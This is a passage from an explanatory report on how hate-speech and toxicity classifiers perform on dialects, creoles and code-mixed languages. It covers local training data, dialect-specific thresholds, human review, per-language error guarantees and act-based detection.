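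Local data made the largest difference. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3% when trained on Singaporean comments alone, compared with 45.3% when trained on public English data alone. Combining the two datasets raised the average only to 81.5%. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil data cut the F1 on one Tamil test from 66.5% to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the machine translation lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong.

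#### How it compares with commercial services

On the Singaporean benchmark RabakBench, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1% on Singlish, while the best commercial service, Amazon's, had 69.6%. Two of the paper's tables disagree about whether LionGuard 2 scored 87.8% on Chinese and 78.4% on Malay or the reverse, but no competitor scored above 74.0% on either language. On Tamil, LionGuard 2 scored 66.6%, behind Google's service at 73.4%.

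These comparisons favour LionGuard 2 because its developers helped to create RabakBench and both use the same definitions of harm. The commercial services follow their own policies, so the team matched the services' categories to its own before scoring them. Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what a platform should forbid.

LionGuard 2 lost its overall lead in a separate test of 391 cases that native speakers wrote in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its F1 across the three languages was 72.7%, compared with 74.2% for Microsoft's service. It had the highest F1 in Chinese (85.0%) and Malay (81.4%) but scored only 41.1% in Tamil. The test did not cover Singlish separately.

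Neither test shows much about over-flagging. Only 27 of the 166 Malay cases were safe, so a system that flagged every case would have been right 83.7% of the time, more often than LionGuard 2 (79.5%). Tan and colleagues report F1 and accuracy but not separate false-positive and miss rates. They also report that on 10% of RabakBench's Singlish texts, LionGuard 2's overall verdict was "unsafe" even though none of its scores for specific kinds of harm reached the threshold. They call this mismatch conservative, and it does err on the side of catching harm, but any of those texts that were harmless are false positives.

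Other countries could copy the method cheaply if they have large local forums and an embedding model that handles their languages, but many creoles lack one or both. The developers also depend on OpenAI, since they may have to retrain and retest the classifier whenever the company changes its embedding model.

### Telling the model about the conversation or the speaker

Local training data is not enough to classify posts whose meaning depends on the conversation or the author. To test the effect of conversation, Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write a comment to precede each post and a reply to follow it, in a friendly and a hostile version. The added context changed some of the human labels. Labels for posts about Muslims, women and Black people more often changed from harmless to toxic, while labels for posts about the other groups more often changed from toxic to harmless.

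Models made poor use of the same context. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 69.7% of all test items but only 65.2% of those with a conversation, and every other model also did worse on them. The model trained on the group members' labels lost less than a percentage point, and its training data had included such conversations. A platform that only adds the surrounding comments to a prompt may therefore gain little unless its model has been trained on labelled conversations. Real conversations could give different results, since they are longer and messier than the three invented comments used in the test.

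Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether models handle reclaimed slurs better when the prompt explains what reclamation is. They used the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected, and counted a slur as reclaimed if most annotators judged it so, assuming the author belonged to the group. Definitions brought GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model closer to the annotators but made Llama 3 and another general model worse. Two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, could not use the definitions because their policies are fixed in training, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use.

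ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, improved the most. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. But the sentence lowered the scores ShieldGemma gave to both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This had much the same effect as raising the threshold, so ShieldGemma probably misses more real abuse, which a developer who looked only at the F1 would not notice. The models in this study are older than those that did well on HateCheck in September 2026, so newer ones may respond better to the same instructions.

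### A separate threshold for each dialect

Setting a higher threshold for a dialect is the cheapest remedy, since it needs no retraining. Its effect depends on how well the classifier separates harmful posts from harmless ones in that dialect. In the earlier example of shifted scores, harmless dialect posts had an average raw score of −1, harmless standard posts averaged −2, and the platform flagged everything above 0. Suppose it now raises the threshold to 1 for the dialect only:

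| Dialect posts | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Miss rate if harmful posts average 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Miss rate if harmful posts average 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% |

If harmful dialect posts average a score of 2, the classifier has scored everything in the dialect one point too high. The new threshold fully corrects this, so the dialect has the same two error rates as the standard variety. More abuse in the dialect stays up than before, but the share is no larger than in the standard variety.

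If harmful dialect posts have an average score of 1, the classifier scores only the harmless dialect posts too high, so the scores of harmful and harmless posts overlap more. The AUC is 0.92 in the dialect and 0.98 in the standard variety. The new threshold gives both varieties the same false positive rate, but half of the harmful dialect posts stay up. A compromise threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag 6.7% of harmless dialect posts and miss 30.9% of harmful ones, and both rates are higher than in the standard variety.

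With 900 harmless and 100 harmful dialect posts, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 spares 122 harmless posts in both cases, but it also lets through 14 more harmful posts in the first case and 34 more in the second. A platform can't tell which case it is in without labelled harmful posts in the dialect, which are the hardest to collect.

The platform also has to identify the dialect correctly. If its software recognises only 80% of harmless dialect posts and the rest keep the old threshold, the false-positive rate falls only to 5.0% instead of 2.3%. If the software mistakes a harmful standard post for dialect, that post's chance of staying up rises from 15.9% to 50%.

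### Sending uncertain posts to people

Platforms that use two thresholds have people review the posts that score in between. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested what mixed language does to such a system. They trained a classifier on English and chose thresholds that kept human review to a minimum while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of harmless posts and wrongly allowing no more than 5% of hateful ones. Then they gave it 3,017 posts in English and in a software-generated mixture of Tamil and English:

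| | English | Tamil-English |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to human review | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless posts flagged automatically | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts allowed automatically | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The system allowed less hate in the mixed posts, mainly because it sent twice as many posts to human reviewers. Review helps only if the reviewers understand Tamil mixed with English, and the reviewers of Tamil whom Elswah and colleagues described were working from machine translations. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a post to review whenever the system treated its English and mixed versions differently. This reduced automatic errors but required still more review. A platform would also have to produce the second version itself, a step they did not test.

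Referral works only if the model is unsure about the posts that need human review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be *more* confident about posts that people disagree on. A platform that refers only low-confidence posts could then decide many disputed ones automatically, including satire and reclaimed slurs.

#### A guarantee for each language

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, studied how to limit automatic errors in every language. They take labelled texts that the classifier has not seen and find the probability that the correct label reaches in 90% of them. For a new text, the system lists every label that reaches this level. If only one does, the system applies it, and otherwise a person decides. The correct label will be on the list about 90% of the time, so at most about 10% of all texts should receive a wrong automatic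 label.

When Vangala and Navya used one cutoff for 16 African languages, the system's list of possible labels included the correct one 90% of the time on average, but only 77.5% of the time for Somali. Setting a separate cutoff for each language brought them all to about 90%, but it raised the share of Somali news articles that needed human review from 9.5% to 42.9%. Less than 8% of Nigerian Pidgin articles needed review. More than 80% of tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga did. The method required only 100 to 200 labelled texts per language, but they had to resemble the texts the system would later receive.

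These tests involved sorting news by topic and tweets by sentiment. The guarantee would be weaker for moderation because it counts all errors together. If 3% of posts are hateful, a system that labels everything harmless is wrong only 3% of the time, so it would meet the 10% limit while missing all the hate. A platform would need a separate limit for harmful posts, and a random sample of 200 posts would contain only about six to set it with.

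#### Who does the reviewing

The number of reviewers limits what referral can achieve. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review the highest-scoring ones. With the number of moderators platforms report, the system prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average across six languages. The simulation assumed a more thorough review than platforms probably carry out, so the same staff might manage more in practice.

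Where no native speakers are available, software may help outsiders judge posts. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), language models collected notes on the cultural background of Korean posts and then judged the posts. Indonesian and German participants decided the cases on which the models disagreed. The combined system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, and people had 83.6% less to review than if they had judged everything. However, the accuracy figures do not show whether fewer harmless posts were flagged or fewer harmful ones were missed, and background information would be harder to find for a small creole than for Korean.

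### Judging what a message does

Sabadin and colleagues propose training classifiers to recognise harmful acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret, demanding money or cutting someone off from friends, instead of associating harm with words and phrases. People do these things in every language, though the words differ. Sabadin and colleagues cite research on online grooming that describes how offenders build trust, isolate the child, test whether the child will comply and introduce sexual topics. Much of this consists of praise and small talk that no slur list would catch.

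They predict that a system that recognises acts will separate harmful messages from harmless look-alikes about as well as an individual native speaker in every language it serves. They also predict that its performance will vary less between languages than that of a system that relies on wording. Neither prediction has been tested, for lack of suitable test sets. The research on grooming also comes almost entirely from English, and largely from conversations between offenders and adults posing as children.

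The approach would require a system to analyse more private and harmless messages, because it has to read more of a conversation to recognise isolation or a gradual build-up of trust. Annotators would still have to decide whether a request for secrecy is sinister, and their judgement could be as culturally biased as it is about swearing. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that a system cannot recognise an act in a language it does not understand.

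For that last reason, the idea suits scams and grooming better than hate speech. A demand for money has a recognisable purpose whatever words the sender uses. In a hateful post, the harmful act is often the insult itself, and a system has to know the local words to recognise the insult, as with "CECA dogs".
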